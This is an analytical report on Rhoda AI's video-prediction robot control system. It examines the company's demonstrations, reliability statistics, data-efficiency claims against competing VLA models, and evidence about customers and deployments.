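The first two are quite convincing. An engineer could give the model a photograph of a box with a torn flap and see whether the generated gripper reaches for the other flap or closes on empty air, without moving a real arm. The engineer could also compare two versions of the model by running both on the same hundred photographs. Because the inverse dynamics model works from the predicted video, the video is part of what causes the movement. That makes it better evidence than an explanation that a separate program produces afterwards, although it shows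 only what the robot will attempt, not why.

Stored predictions would also help to find the cause of a failure. If the robot misses a flap and the predicted video shows the same miss, the error is in the video model. If the video shows a good grasp but the real gripper ends up 2 cm away, the error is in the translation of video into movement or in the arm itself. If the gripper moves exactly as predicted but the flap tears instead of lifting, the model predicted the cardboard's behavior incorrectly. These faults need different fixes, and they are harder to tell apart with a controller that outputs only joint commands.

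Rollouts are a more doubtful way to verify safe behaviour, because the same model generates both the robot's actions and their results. If the model has learned that cardboard never tears, every rollout will show an intact flap. Rollouts can therefore reveal dangerous behaviour, but harmless ones don't show that the real robot will be safe. Errors also build up over a long rollout, making its later seconds less trustworthy.

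NVIDIA describes a small experiment that shows how good a faulty prediction can look. Google's video generator Veo 3.1 was given a single image of a robot arm beside a toaster and asked to show the arm pushing down the lever, then picking up an orange. The motion was smooth, the background stayed stable, and the arm went to the right objects in the right order. But the simple two-part gripper turned into a four-fingered hand, and the arm became a different model with fewer joints. The lever never went all the way down, and at some points the hand seemed to pull it up.

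This was one attempt with a general video generator that nobody had adapted to the robot. Post-training on Rhoda's own robots should largely fix the wrong hand and the wrong arm. The unfinished lever matters more in a factory because a viewer could easily overlook it. The Kempner Institute's *Large Video Planner*, a Harvard post about a video model built to plan robot actions, reports that 59.3% of the model's videos showed the task completed, against 39.3% for the next-best model. Those videos came from a different system and from deliberately varied everyday scenes, so the rate is weak evidence of how a Rhoda robot would do on a familiar job. It does show that even a specialized model can often produce a coherent video in which the job doesn't get done.

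A correct video can still lead to a wrong movement, because images leave out much of what a robot needs to know. A gripper looks the same whether it squeezes a metal part gently or hard, and a full box may look like an empty one until the arm tries to lift it. The arm's mechanics add further error because a springy joint sags more under a heavy load, so the same command leaves the gripper in a different place depending on what it is holding. This helps explain Singh's requirement, reported by TBPN Digest, that the arm respond linearly.

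The closed loop can correct some of these errors. If the gripper ends up a centimetre too low, the next frames show it there, and the following prediction can bring it back up. The loop helps less when the first wrong movement can't be undone, such as when a blade cuts too deep and damages the goods inside the box.

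## What did the demonstrations show, and what do they prove?

Most of the public evidence for how FutureVision performs in disorderly conditions is video that Rhoda made of its own robots. The March 2026 technical post covers four tasks. Decanting and container breakdown are customer tasks, which factories and warehouses already pay people to do, and Rhoda published a long uncut recording of each. Returns processing is also ordinary warehouse work, but Rhoda used it to compare a model with a long memory to one with a short memory. The shell game is a laboratory test. A company can film a customer's task in its own laboratory, so even the decanting and breakdown videos are weaker evidence than a run at a customer's site under the customer's control.

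### Unpacking boxes of bearings

*Decanting* means moving goods from a supplier's packaging into containers that suit the factory. In Rhoda's demonstration, the robot unpacks 10 kg boxes of bearings, tips the bearings into a tote (a reusable plastic bin) and sorts the packaging. Rhoda post-trained the model on 11 hours of data from this task and published an uncut video of a 90-minute run. The video remains one of the company's main demonstrations. *Why traditional robotics data collection is obsolete and what replaces it* (Oitzman, 2026), a podcast page with Chan as the guest, describes the video as showing a two-armed robot controlled by a DVA model.

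The disorder consists of broken straps, torn bags and boxes in odd orientations. The boxes are probably the easiest of these for any robot with a camera to handle. A broken strap may hang anywhere, and a torn bag can spill bearings before the tote is in position.

Ten kilograms of loose steel shifts as the box tilts, so the load on the arms changes during the pour in ways that are hard to predict from camera images. A successful pour therefore suggests that the inverse dynamics model and the arms can handle a shifting load, at least for this product.

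It also helps explain why Rhoda uses industrial arms, since many humanoid robots couldn't do this job all day. Wooten told Koetsier that many of the humanoids his company surveyed were specified to carry about three kilograms, and that a maker who advertised ten might mean a brief peak.

The robot may have learned to handle damaged packaging, such as a torn bag, from the 11 hours of recordings themselves. If a person steering the robot took two minutes per box, the recordings would contain 330 boxes. A fault that affects one box in 20 would appear in about 16 of them, while a fault that affects one in 1,000 would probably not appear at all.

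If so, the video shows that the whole system can handle torn bags, but it provides little evidence about whether internet video is the reason. An engineer could test this by post-training a VLA model on the same 11 hours and giving it the same boxes. An engineer could also introduce a fault that never occurs in the recordings, such as a bag taped to the inside of the box, and see whether the robot still gets the bearings out.

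### Breaking down heavy containers

In Rhoda's second long demonstration, a robot breaks down containers, which means taking them apart or folding them up to save space. The containers weigh about 50 pounds (23 kg), close to the 25 kg that Singh wants a robot to lift all day. Rhoda used 17 hours of task data and published 160 minutes of uncut video.

Debris and hidden corners make this task unpredictable. Debris has no standard shape or position, and hidden corners require the robot to work on something its cameras can't currently see. The model might remember a corner from before an arm or side panel blocked the view, or it might infer the corner's position from the rest of the container, since containers of one type all have the same shape. A successful run doesn't show which happened, and inferring the position wouldn't require long memory.

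Both tasks took a little more data than the "as little as ten hours" in the press release. Wooten cited eight to ten hours of data for unpacking something and recycling the materials, which sounds much like decanting, while RoboPapers gives a minimum of 20 hours for new multi-step tasks. The figures don't contradict each other, since tasks differ, but a customer with a job like these should probably plan for ten to 20 hours. That is still far less than the tens of thousands of hours that some VLA developers have collected.

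These totals cover only the data for one task. RoboPapers also reports that Rhoda pre-trained its base model on hundreds of years of video, and a century of video is about 877,000 hours. Rhoda can reuse that training for every customer, so an estimate of what it takes to add a task can fairly leave it out, but a comparison of how much two models learn from all their data would have to include it.

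### Two tests of memory

In returns processing, which handles goods that shoppers send back, Rhoda's robot unpacks an item, inspects it, folds it, repacks it and puts it in a bin. Items that need folding are hard to handle because they are soft and come out of the package in no particular shape. Keeping track of which steps are done may be even harder.

A shirt looks much the same before and after an inspection. In the training recordings, similar pictures of an unfolded shirt are sometimes followed by an inspection and sometimes by folding, so a model that sees only the current picture can't tell which comes next. If it chose between them at random each time, it would fold half the shirts without inspecting them and inspect a quarter of them at least twice.

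Rhoda showed this kind of fault by restricting a model to the last eight frames. The model repeated steps it had already finished. At ten frames a second, eight frames cover less than a second, so the inspection drops out of the model's context almost as soon as it ends. A context of hundreds of frames still includes the inspection.

This demonstration is the most informative about why the system works, because it changes one part of the design and shows what goes wrong. It is a fair test of memory if the two models otherwise had the same design and training. The result also matters for factories, because a robot can handle every object correctly and still fail by doing a step at the wrong time.

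The comparison doesn't show that a robot needs a video model to remember what it has done. Torne, Pertsch and colleagues (2026), mostly at Physical Intelligence, the company behind Pi-0.5, gave a VLA model a short-term memory made of video and a long-term memory made of text. The system handles tasks of up to fifteen minutes, such as cleaning a kitchen, and keeps a written summary of finished steps, such as wiping the counter. Rhoda's context may cover only about half a minute, so for a long job, a written note that a shirt has passed inspection might work better than video of the inspection.

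The shell game needs a more visual kind of memory. Somebody hides an object under one of several identical cups and shuffles them, and the player has to pick the right cup. The final image doesn't show where the object is, and a player who misses one swap may do no better than guessing. A model with eight frames of context would lose track of the object as soon as the shuffle lasted longer than that. Written notes would also be awkward, because the system would have to update them after every swap.

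A few rounds of the game can provide good evidence of memory, because with three cups, a guesser wins three rounds in a row only once in 27 attempts. But the conditions are clean, with nothing torn or dirty, and few factory jobs resemble the game. The nearest equivalent might be when a part rolls behind a box and the robot has to fetch it later. Rhoda also credits the long context with letting a robot imitate a person after one demonstration, but that tests learning a new task, not coping with disorder in a familiar one.

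### How much an uninterrupted run can show

The two long videos bear on how often somebody has to help the robot, which matters more to a plant manager than memory does. If interventions happen at random, at an average rate of λ per hour, the chance of having none in T hours is e^(−λT). A robot that needs help once an hour on average will therefore get through 90 minutes without any about 22% of the time (e^(−1.5) ≈ 0.22).

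A clean run makes high intervention rates implausible. The usual 95% upper bound is the rate at which a run that long would be clean only 5% of the time. Setting the probability of a clean run, e^(−λT), equal to 0.05 gives λ = ln(20)/T, or about 3/T. The bound is about 2 interventions an hour for the 1.5-hour decanting run and about 1.1 an hour for the 2.67-hour container run.

Over an eight-hour shift, those bounds come to 16 interventions for decanting and nine for container breakdown. The true rates could be close to zero, but the decanting video alone barely rules out 16 stops a shift, which would be a nuisance in most factories.

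The table gives the chance of a clean run for robots with different true rates.

| Average rate of interventions | Chance of a clean 90 minutes | Chance of a clean 160 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Two an hour | 5% | 0.5% |
| One an hour | 22% | 7% |
| One every two hours | 47% | 26% |
| One per eight-hour shift | 83% | 72% |

In the last two rows, one robot needs four times as much help as the other, so their value to a customer is very different. Yet the better robot is less than twice as likely to get through 90 minutes without help. Even the longer run separates them only modestly, with a 72% chance for the better robot and 26% for the other.

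A test with no failures can put a bound on the failure rate, but the usual method can't produce a single best estimate from it. That method, which Roltsch (2024) describes as the classical test, divides operating time by the number of failures, which here is zero. Engineers sometimes use the failure rate that would give a run a 50% chance of having no failures. That rate is 0.46 interventions an hour for decanting and 0.26 for the containers, or about four and two per shift. PTC's *Zero Failure Calculations*, a guide for reliability engineers, warns against reading much into such a figure.

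A stricter and more useful target would be one intervention per eight-hour shift, or 0.125 per hour. To bring the 95% upper bound down to that rate, Rhoda would need T = 3 ÷ 0.125 = 24 hours without an intervention. Nine intervention-free runs as long as the container video would be enough.

A robot that needs help once a shift on average has only a 5% chance of running for 24 hours without an intervention, so it would almost certainly fail this test. But a robot that needs help once every ten shifts would also fail about one time in four. Requiring a spotless run is rather harsh, and it tempts a company to keep trying until it gets one. Rhoda could establish the same bound with one intervention in 38 hours or two in 50. A complete log of a working week, including failures, would be more convincing than one afternoon without any.

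All of this assumes a constant rate. Roltsch writes that testers make this assumption for convenience, and the US National Academies point out that the failure rate of a repairable system may rise as its parts age. A motor won't wear noticeably in 90 minutes, but tape residue could build up on a gripper, or a bin could fill with cardboard until the next piece falls out. Sunlight could reach the bench later in the day. A short run may end before any of these causes trouble.

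Boxes from one delivery also tend to resemble each other. If a supplier packed a pallet neatly, a robot that handles the first box is more likely to handle the next 40. A customer would learn more from 90 minutes of operation spread over several weeks and suppliers than from 90 minutes with one pallet.

### A long run says less about rare damage

The bounds above cover all boxes together, and most boxes may have little wrong with them. At two minutes per box, the decanting robot handles 45 boxes in an hour and a half. If one bag in 20 is torn, only two or three of those boxes contain a torn bag.

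If the run included two torn bags and the robot handled both correctly, that would be far weaker evidence than we have about the run as a whole. A robot that succeeds with only 22% of torn bags would handle two out of two correctly about one time in 20 (0.22 × 0.22 ≈ 0.05). To show with the same confidence that the robot succeeds with at least 90% of torn bags, Rhoda would need 29 successes in a row. At one torn bag in 20 boxes, that would take about 580 boxes and more than 19 hours.

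A quicker way is to damage the packaging on purpose. An engineer could tear 30 bags, mix them with ordinary ones and finish the test in an afternoon. But people may tear bags more neatly than a forklift does, so it would be wise to test some accidentally damaged ones too.

Rhoda hasn't said how the boxes in its demonstrations came to be disordered. They might have arrived that way from a supplier, or staff might have broken the straps and turned the boxes themselves. If staff did it, they may have chosen kinds of damage the robot could manage, without meaning to mislead anyone. People who work with a robot every day learn where it tends to fail and can easily avoid those cases without thinking.

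### If the published run was the best one

Even the modest bounds of 2 and 1.1 interventions an hour depend on another assumption, that Rhoda would have published the same run if it had gone badly, and few companies would. Rhoda hasn't published the number of attempts it made, so nobody can tell how much of the success in the videos was due to luck.

If a robot needs help once an hour on average, it has a 22% chance of completing a 90-minute run without help. In five attempts, the chance of at least one such run is 72%. If Rhoda had made five attempts and published one that needed no help, the upper bound for decanting would rise from 2 interventions an hour to about 3.1.

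A company could also leave the camera running and start again after each failure. A robot that needs help twice an hour would take about nine and a half hours, on average, to complete 90 minutes in a row without help. A small team could do that in two days. The same robot would take about 103 hours to complete 160 minutes, because the expected time grows exponentially with the length of the run. A robot that needs help once an hour would complete 160 minutes after about 13 hours.

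So selection could plausibly explain the decanting video even if the robot were fairly unreliable, but it is a much less plausible explanation for the container video. There is no sign that Rhoda kept trying in this way. The calculation only shows how much a reader has to take on trust, and Rhoda could remove most of the doubt by stating the number of attempts.

Readers also have to take Rhoda's word that nobody briefly took over the robot by teleoperation. An uncut video would show someone reaching in to straighten a box, but not a remote operator. A published control log would let readers check this.

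### Why the long videos are still good evidence

These objections are much stronger against the short, edited clips that are common in robotics. A clean 30-second clip gives an upper bound of 360 interventions an hour, which rules out almost nothing. An editor can also splice together the best moments of a bad day. Rhoda gave up that option by publishing uncut footage of 90 and 160 minutes, which let viewers see the slow and awkward parts.

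Gizmodo's *This Video of Hilariously Slow Robots Putting Olive Oil in a Bag* similarly praises a video from Humanoid, a British robotics company, for showing what such robots can and can't do when they work autonomously. The robots are slow and rather dull to watch, but the video is more informative than a polished clip would have been.

People outside the company can also use the uncut videos to count the boxes, time each one and note every grasp that slips. The slips may be the most interesting part. If the gripper misses a strap and then gets it on the second try, the video is direct evidence of recovery, which gets little attention in the press release. A video with no misses would make the robot look better but wouldn't show how it responds to a mistake.

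The materials also strengthen the evidence. Bags, straps and cardboard bend and tear, so their shape depends on how they've been handled. Developers can't easily train for this in simulation, because an accurate model of crumpling plastic is difficult to build and slow to run. Ninety minutes of such work is an achievement, and it would be hard to fake with a fixed sequence of movements.

The videos support the conclusion that, with 11 to 17 hours of task data, Rhoda's robots can do at least two heavy, messy jobs for a couple of hours at a time, including handling some damaged packaging and some parts that are out of sight. A conventional programmed arm could not readily do this. The jobs also fit the bounded variability that Wooten wanted in early uses, but the videos fall well short of showing that the robots are reliable enough to leave alone for a shift.

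### Success, speed and layout

Rhoda didn't publish success rates for the tasks. A count of interventions misses mistakes that the robot makes without stopping. For example, it could drop a plastic bag into the cardboard bin or throw away a bag with a bearing still inside. The factory would find out later, when the recycling firm rejected the cardboard or the stock count was one bearing short. A useful success rate would require somebody to check the tote and the bins after each box.

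The demonstrations also include no comparison with a worker's speed. A viewer can time the robot, but would need to time an experienced person with the same boxes to judge the result. A slow robot can sometimes make up for its speed by working through the night, but many of the sites Rhoda is aiming for already run three shifts, which is partly why Wooten chose them. If the robot worked at half a person's speed there, the customer would need two robots at each workstation to keep up.

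The largest gap between the claims and the videos is in layout. At launch, Rhoda said that layouts, materials and workflows keep changing in production. The materials vary a lot in the long demonstrations, but the basic workflow stays the same from one box or container to the next, and Rhoda hasn't published any test in which it changed the layout.

Wooten told Koetsier that industrial arms usually stand on a fixed platform, and that Rhoda was starting with jobs that suit that setup. The tote and the bins can then stay in the same place all day. From 11 hours of recordings at one workstation, a model could learn to put cardboard on the left without learning to look for the cardboard bin.

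A simple test would show whether the robot had learned only the task or the workstation as well. After an hour of normal work, somebody could swap the cardboard and plastic bins, move the tote 30 cm and raise the bench by 5 cm. Such changes are practical to test. Torne and colleagues include one in their work, requiring the robot to adjust its grasp of a chopstick to the height of the table. If Rhoda's robot kept dropping cardboard on the left, into what was now the plastic bin, it would have learned the workstation along with the task.

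## What happens when the item or the task is new?

Swapping the bins changes the workstation, but the job is still the one in the robot's training recordings. Replacing the bearings with glass bottles would be a harder test. The box, the straps and the bag might look the same, and a robot that had learned to tip ten kilograms of steel into a tote could easily tip the bottles in too and break them. It would not have learned from 11 hours of bearing recordings to take them out a few at a time.

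Nearly all of Rhoda's factory evidence concerns variation within a trained task. For both decanting and container breakdown, Rhoda collected recordings of the same job the robot later did on video. The torn bags and debris were complications within those jobs. Rhoda did not indicate that the components in its manufacturing evaluation were new to the robot. A robot could do very well in all three cases and still need days of preparation for a new product.

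### What each batch of data covers

How much preparation a robot needs depends on what has changed, because Rhoda trains its system on three separate bodies of data.

| Data | Amount | What it covers | When Rhoda needs more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web video for pre-training | Hundreds of millions of videos | How things generally look and move | For a new base model |
| Robot recordings for the inverse dynamics model | About 10 hours | How one type of robot's movements change the picture | For another type of robot |
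| Teleoperation data for post-training | About 10 to 20 hours | One task | For each new task |

Rhoda uses robot data only in post-training, according to its launch description as reproduced by Evertiq (2026). This stage teaches the model how its particular robot behaves and how to turn predicted video into movement. The press release's figure of "as little as ten hours" is for a new task, so a first task on an unfamiliar arm would take more like 20 to 30 hours in total.

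The web videos include clips with no obvious connection to robots, such as waves on a beach, according to TBPN Digest. Singh's theory is that the model learns general physics from all of them. This may well help it predict how an unfamiliar bag will sag. But the model can't learn from web video that a particular customer wants bags in the left bin, or that certain bottles must stand upright. Somebody has to show or tell the robot what the job requires, and for now Rhoda mostly does this with teleoperation data.

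A new type of robot may also need more than a new inverse dynamics model. The video model learns each task from recordings of a particular arm, so it predicts videos of that arm. If a customer wants to use its own KUKA arm, the model has to predict videos of an arm with a different shape and reach doing the same task.

In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues tested this kind of transfer with a VLA model that Physical Intelligence built in 2026. Its training data included small, light robots doing laundry, but showed a pair of much heavier UR5e arms doing only other tasks. The model folded shirts successfully with the heavy arms 80% of the time. Ten experienced operators, also folding shirts with those arms for the first time, succeeded 80.6% of the time. Skills can evidently carry over between robots, at least in a VLA model with very varied training data.

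### Where the 10,000 hours come from

Rhoda presents its ten hours as a huge reduction in training data. Wooten told Koetsier that some VLA models have needed "on the order of 10,000 hours" of data for "a pretty simple task", compared with eight to ten hours for a fairly complicated one at Rhoda. Koetsier asked in the headline whether this meant 1,000 times less training data. On launch day, Singh had put the figure for VLA models even higher, at tens of thousands of hours.

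Wooten didn't name a model, but his figure matches the training data for π0, a VLA model that Physical Intelligence introduced in 2024. *Benchmarking the Generality of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) puts that data at about 10,000 hours across 68 tasks and seven robot configurations. Physical Intelligence likewise describes its base models as pre-trained on more than 10,000 hours of robot data and suitable for fine-tuning, or post-training. These hours are general preparation, so their counterpart at Rhoda is the web video. Divided equally among the 68 tasks, they come to only about 150 hours each. The tasks are also broad. Clearing a table, for example, includes many kinds of dishes, cutlery and rubbish.

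Adding a task to the finished base model took far less data. In *π0* (2024), the paper that introduced the model, the simplest tasks needed five hours of post-training data and the most complex needed 100 or more. When Physical Intelligence (2025) released the model for others to use, it reported that one to 20 hours of data had been enough for a variety of tasks, but warned that other people's results might vary. Rhoda's 10 to 20 hours fall within that range.

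The thousandfold saving therefore seems to come from comparing a competitor's pre-training with Rhoda's post-training. Some developer may have spent 10,000 hours on one simple task, but π0 needed far fewer.

The claim still reflects a real saving, because Rhoda uses web video instead of the 10,000 hours of robot recordings, which are slow and expensive to make. The saving per task depends on how many tasks share the same pre-training. Suppose, for example, that π0 needs ten hours for each new task, while Rhoda needs 15, plus ten hours once for its type of arm.

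| Tasks sharing the base model | π0, robot hours per task | Rhoda, robot hours per task | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,010 | 25 | 400 |
| 100 | 110 | 15 | 7 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 15 | 1.3 |

The saving matters most to a company building its first base model. A customer adding one task to a model that someone else has pre-trained only has to supply the last few hours of data, and Rhoda has no clear advantage in that case.

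The comparison looks even less favorable to Rhoda with newer models. In April 2026 the robotics company Generalist introduced GEN-1 and reported that it had reached 99% success on several simple tasks, such as folding boxes and packing phones, with about one hour of robot data for each. GEN-1's pre-training data contained no robot recordings, so the model had to learn about both the robot and the task from that hour. By the measure Rhoda uses, GEN-1 needs about a tenth as much data as FutureVision.

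Comparing Rhoda with GEN-1 on task data alone would be unfair to Rhoda, for much the same reason that Rhoda's comparison is unfair to π0. A low figure for task data may only mean that the developer did more of the work beforehand. Generalist pre-trained GEN-1 on half a million hours of recordings of people wearing special devices while they worked. Somebody had to build and distribute those devices and collect the recordings, whereas Rhoda's web videos already existed.

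Physical Intelligence has gone further in the same direction. According to Ai and colleagues, π0.7 can make espresso, build boxes and fold laundry without task-specific post-training, although its general training data included those tasks. But customers still have to upload their own data and fine-tune a model for each application under the paid or partner access that Physical Intelligence announced in October in *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026).

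### What a fair comparison would hold equal

A fair test of data efficiency would give Rhoda's model and a VLA model the same robot, task and recordings. An engineer could post-train each model on 1, 3, 10 and 30 hours of decanting recordings and count how many boxes out of 100 each version unpacks correctly. If Rhoda's model did as well with 3 hours as the VLA model did with 30, that would be good evidence for Rhoda's claim.

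The test also needs a fixed standard of success, because a robot can "learn" a task to very different levels. Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* (August 2026) reports that a newer model averaged 83% success on short tasks after five minutes of data for each. A developer could announce that this model learns a task in five minutes, but that would be of little use to a factory manager who needs 99% success. Without success rates from Rhoda, nobody can tell how reliable its model is after the ten hours.

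The size of a task matters too. *π0* points out that many researchers have counted picking up a cup and picking up a plate as two tasks. Learning Rhoda's whole decanting job from 11 hours of data may well be more impressive than learning to put a phone in a case from one hour.

How closely the new task resembles the pre-training data also matters. The π0 researchers ranked the difficulty of their test tasks on this basis. Folding a towel counted as easy because the model had trained on folding shirts, while replacing a paper towel roll counted as hard because the pre-training data contained no such items. A developer who chooses only easy tasks can report very low data requirements. It would be difficult to check whether Rhoda had done this, since few people could say what hundreds of millions of web videos leave out.

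Finally, the comparison should list pre-training separately, including the type of data and the computing time. In Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, models with more pre-training succeeded more often with the same 5.6 hours of task data, so listing only the hours of task data would have left out the main reason for the improvement.

### Learning from one example

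Rhoda has also demonstrated a way to give a robot a new task without new robot recordings. In its technical post, a person sorts objects or draws something once, and the robot then does the same. The model takes the example as context and predicts what the robot should do next, without retraining. Researchers call this *one-shot learning*.

The new element was the person's example, which showed how to sort the objects or what to draw. The movements were probably familiar, because Rhoda had trained the model on a narrow set of tasks. The robot had to work out from a single example which of its existing skills the person wanted it to use, but it didn't have to learn how to grasp an object or draw a line.

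A narrow training set makes such a demonstration hard to interpret. If a person sorts three objects into two trays, there are only eight possible results (2³). A model that had trained on all eight would only need to recognize the one it had just been shown. Drawing allows more novel tasks because a person might draw any shape, but it involves none of the tearing and shifting weight that make factory work difficult. A more demanding test would use objects and a sorting rule that are not in the robot recordings.

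Rhoda published no success rates for these demonstrations. Generalist published success rates for GEN-1.5, which averaged 59% across ten short tasks after a single demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds. The tasks included opening zippers and jars and taking money out of a wallet. Generalist calls the success rates modest and says skills learned this way are more brittle than those learned through fine-tuning.

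For most of Generalist's demonstrations, a person uses a pair of handheld grippers that record movements as well as images, and imitation of bare hands works only in some cases. Rhoda's robots apparently just watch a person, which would be much more convenient in a warehouse. It would also be harder for the model, because a hand has a different shape from a gripper and the video comes without a separate record of the movements.

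Ted Xiao, a robotics researcher who worked on Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics, called learning from one demonstration the field's "holy grail" and GEN-1.5 the best result so far, according to *Gen1.5 模型带来重要进展* on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. In September 2026 another competitor, Skild AI, launched S1, a model that can learn an unfamiliar task from one video without retraining, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Skild AI utilise l'IA physique de NVIDIA pour apprendre de nouvelles tâches* (2026). One-shot learning therefore no longer sets Rhoda apart.

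### When instructions might be enough

Wooten conceded to Koetsier in July 2026 that a warehouse that receives a new type of item every couple of hours can't spend hours recording each one. It needs a robot that can start as soon as somebody explains or demonstrates the job. Rhoda had shown "a couple of human-following demos" and was still doing a lot of research on this ability.

Wooten said that performing tasks from text or visual instruction alone felt "one to two years away", which would mean mid-2027 to mid-2028. He added that predictions are hard, and he didn't say how complicated the tasks would be or how often the robot would succeed.

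Competitors could already do some of this when he spoke. π0.7 can carry out a few short tasks on instruction, such as scooping rice into a cooker, although Physical Intelligence had collected no robot data for them. For a longer task, such as cooking a sweet potato in an air fryer, a simple request doesn't work, but a person can talk the robot through it, telling it to open the air fryer, pick up the potato and so on. The researchers then use these spoken steps to train a second model that gives the instructions itself, so the robot learns the task without teleoperation.

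Ai and colleagues report success rates of 60% to 80% for unseen tasks and unfamiliar combinations of task and robot, compared with more than 90% for many familiar tasks. They admit they can't be certain that an "unseen" task is really new to the model, because it was trained on so much data. Wooten's date seems plausible for simple jobs on this evidence, but reaching the reliability a factory needs could easily take longer.

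### A warehouse where the stock keeps changing

If the warehouse in Wooten's example receives a new type of item every two hours around the clock, it receives 12 a day. At eight to ten hours of recordings each, these would require 96 to 120 hours of recordings a day. People would have to steer four or five robots day and night to make the recordings, and each item would be gone before the robot had learned to pack it.

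A line that runs three shifts, five days a week, operates for about 6,000 hours a year, so ten hours of recording takes up less than 0.2% of that time for an item that stays all year. For an item that stays only a week, the share is about 8%, which might still be acceptable. Some of the recording time could count as production, because the person steering the robot can pack real orders.

Many new items don't need their own recordings. A carton with a different label but the same size and weight should give the robot little trouble. The amount of recording a warehouse must do depends on the share of new items that the robot can handle without new data. If it can handle 90% of them, the remaining 10% require an average of about 12 hours of recordings a day. At 99%, the average falls to a little over an hour a day, which one person could manage. Rhoda hasn't published this share, which would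 be more useful to a warehouse than the number of hours per task.

A warehouse could test how well the robot handles new items before signing a contract. It would pick 100 items from its stock, and Rhoda would record ten hours of training data on 50 of them, or 12 minutes each. The robot would then try to pack each of the other 50 several times. If it did nearly as well with those as with the first 50, it would have learned to pack goods of that general kind, and the warehouse could treat packing as one task. If it did much worse, Wooten's pessimistic calculation would apply.

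One-shot learning would remove most of the recording work, but at the success rates published so far, it would add the work of fixing failures. A robot that succeeds with 59% of new items would complete a kit of five such items about 7% of the time (0.59⁵ ≈ 0.07). Even at 83%, it would complete only 39% of the kits. Someone would have to stand beside the robot to fix the rest, and might pack the kits faster without it.

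Until the rates improve, it is probably best for the robot to handle familiar items and for people to handle the rest. The warehouse can't rely on the robot to separate the two, because the video model will predict a way to handle an unfamiliar item whether or not it is a good one. The warehouse's stock system can separate them more safely by checking each barcode against a list of approved items and sending unlisted items to a packing station staffed by a person.

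## Who are the customers, and what has been deployed?

No warehouse operator has said publicly that it uses Rhoda's robots. Rhoda named no customer at its launch, and neither the company nor any customer appears to have announced a robot in regular production by early December 2026. Rhoda has disclosed some unnamed partners, several trials, one performance figure from a manufacturer and a plan to begin deployments before the end of the year.

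### The unnamed partners

In its launch release, Rhoda AI wrote that it "works with leading industrial partners across manufacturing and logistics". A partner could be a company that pays for robots, lends a workstation for a trial, or has only discussed its needs. Wooten told Koetsier that Rhoda had talked to dozens of customers and evaluated hundreds of possible uses. But he was explaining how the company chose a robot design, so most of this was probably market research.

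The most specific disclosure at launch was SiliconANGLE's report that Rhoda had run successful tests with an automotive firm using off-the-shelf parts. The report did not name the firm, the task or the measure of success. Rhoda also claims on its website to have customers in manufacturing, logistics and e-commerce, according to *Rhoda AI*, a company profile on the job site Simplify.

Manufacturers often forbid suppliers to name them, especially during a trial that may fail, so the missing names don't count against Rhoda. But they do mean that no customer has publicly vouched for the results.

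### The two-minute result

Rhoda's only published performance figure from a manufacturer is a cycle time of under two minutes, without intervention, in what it called a high-volume manufacturing evaluation. The job was a "component-processing workflow". Rhoda says the robot beat the customer's targets but hasn't published them, so we can't tell by how much. Some targets may have measured something other than speed, such as the share of undamaged parts. Customers can also set easier targets for a trial than for regular production, because a trial is mainly a test of whether the idea is worth pursuing. "High-volume" probably describes the factory rather than the number of parts the robot handled, which is unknown.

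Rhoda has not said that this was the decanting job in its video. It could be, since bearings are components, but "component processing" could also mean loading parts into a machine. If the two are the same job, the video gives outsiders some idea of what the customer evaluated. Otherwise, Rhoda has experience with another industrial task that outsiders can't inspect.

Whether two minutes is fast enough depends partly on the price. Mayfield expects about $100 million in yearly revenue from 1,000 deployed robots, or $100,000 per robot. On a line that runs 6,000 hours a year, a robot with a two-minute cycle would complete 180,000 cycles at about 56 cents each. If the workers at that station cost $250,000 a year, the middle of the range Wooten gave, they would have to finish each cycle in less than 48 seconds to be cheaper than the robot. Even a fairly slow robot could save money, provided it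 needs little help. However, the $100,000 figure comes from an investor's forecast, and Rhoda hasn't published a price.

### From a trial to regular production

A robot usually goes through several stages between the laboratory and regular work. Rhoda AI's *Senior Applications Engineer*, an advert for a job in Munich, lists a proof of principle, a proof of concept and then "robots as a service", in which the customer pays a recurring fee instead of buying the machine. A proof of principle typically tests whether the robot can do the task at all, and a proof of concept whether it can do so under something like the customer's conditions. Before regular production, the customer also checks the installed system against agreed criteria in a site acceptance test.

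The release's phrase "autonomous operation in production environments" could describe several of these stages. It could even describe a robot that the factory doesn't depend on, tested for one afternoon beside a working assembly line. Rhoda's technical post of the same month referred to proofs of concept, which is a more modest and probably more precise description.

In March 2026, Mayfield wrote of the two-minute result, "That's not a lab result. That's production." In July, four months after the launch, Wooten said Rhoda had used its current hardware for "the proofs of concept we've done so far" and would be "shipping into production this year". The evaluation may well have taken place on a production line, but Wooten's timetable makes it very unlikely that the customer already relied on the robot for its daily output.

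Rhoda AI's *Field Deployment Lead*, another advert for a job in Munich, states: "We will have the first industrial deployments in the field by Q4-2026." One copy is dated 24 July 2026. Yet in March, the company had said it would spend part of its new funding on the "expansion of industrial deployments and customer pilots", which implies that deployments already existed. The advert might mean only Rhoda's first deployments in Europe, but given Wooten's remark, the "deployments" mentioned in March were more likely trials.

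| Evidence | Furthest stage it supports | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|---|
| Long videos of two customer tasks | Laboratory work or a proof of concept | Rhoda, with footage anyone can watch |
| Tests with an automotive firm | Proof of concept | Rhoda, through SiliconANGLE |
| Two-minute cycle, targets beaten | Evaluation on a production line | Rhoda, without the customer's name or records |
| Production shipments in 2026 | Plan for regular production | Wooten |
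| First German site | Plan for regular production | Rhoda's job advert |

The automotive tests and the manufacturing evaluation may be the same trial. Carmakers and their suppliers are high-volume manufacturers, and Rhoda disclosed the tests and the evaluation on the same day.

### The plan for Wolfsburg

The deployment job advert contains the most concrete public information about a Rhoda customer. The new employee would spend the first one or two months in Wolfsburg, Germany, working the day shift while production at the site increased.

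Volkswagen has its headquarters in Wolfsburg (Jander, 2026, *Enterprise AI Profile*). Jens Wiese, the investor whom Rhoda quoted at launch, is a former Volkswagen executive, and Rhoda had already tested its robots with an automotive firm. Volkswagen is therefore an obvious guess for the customer, but the evidence is circumstantial. In the same advert, Rhoda promises work in "real Tier-1 industrial production environments". In the car industry, Tier 1 companies sell parts directly to carmakers, so the customer could instead be a supplier with a plant in the city.

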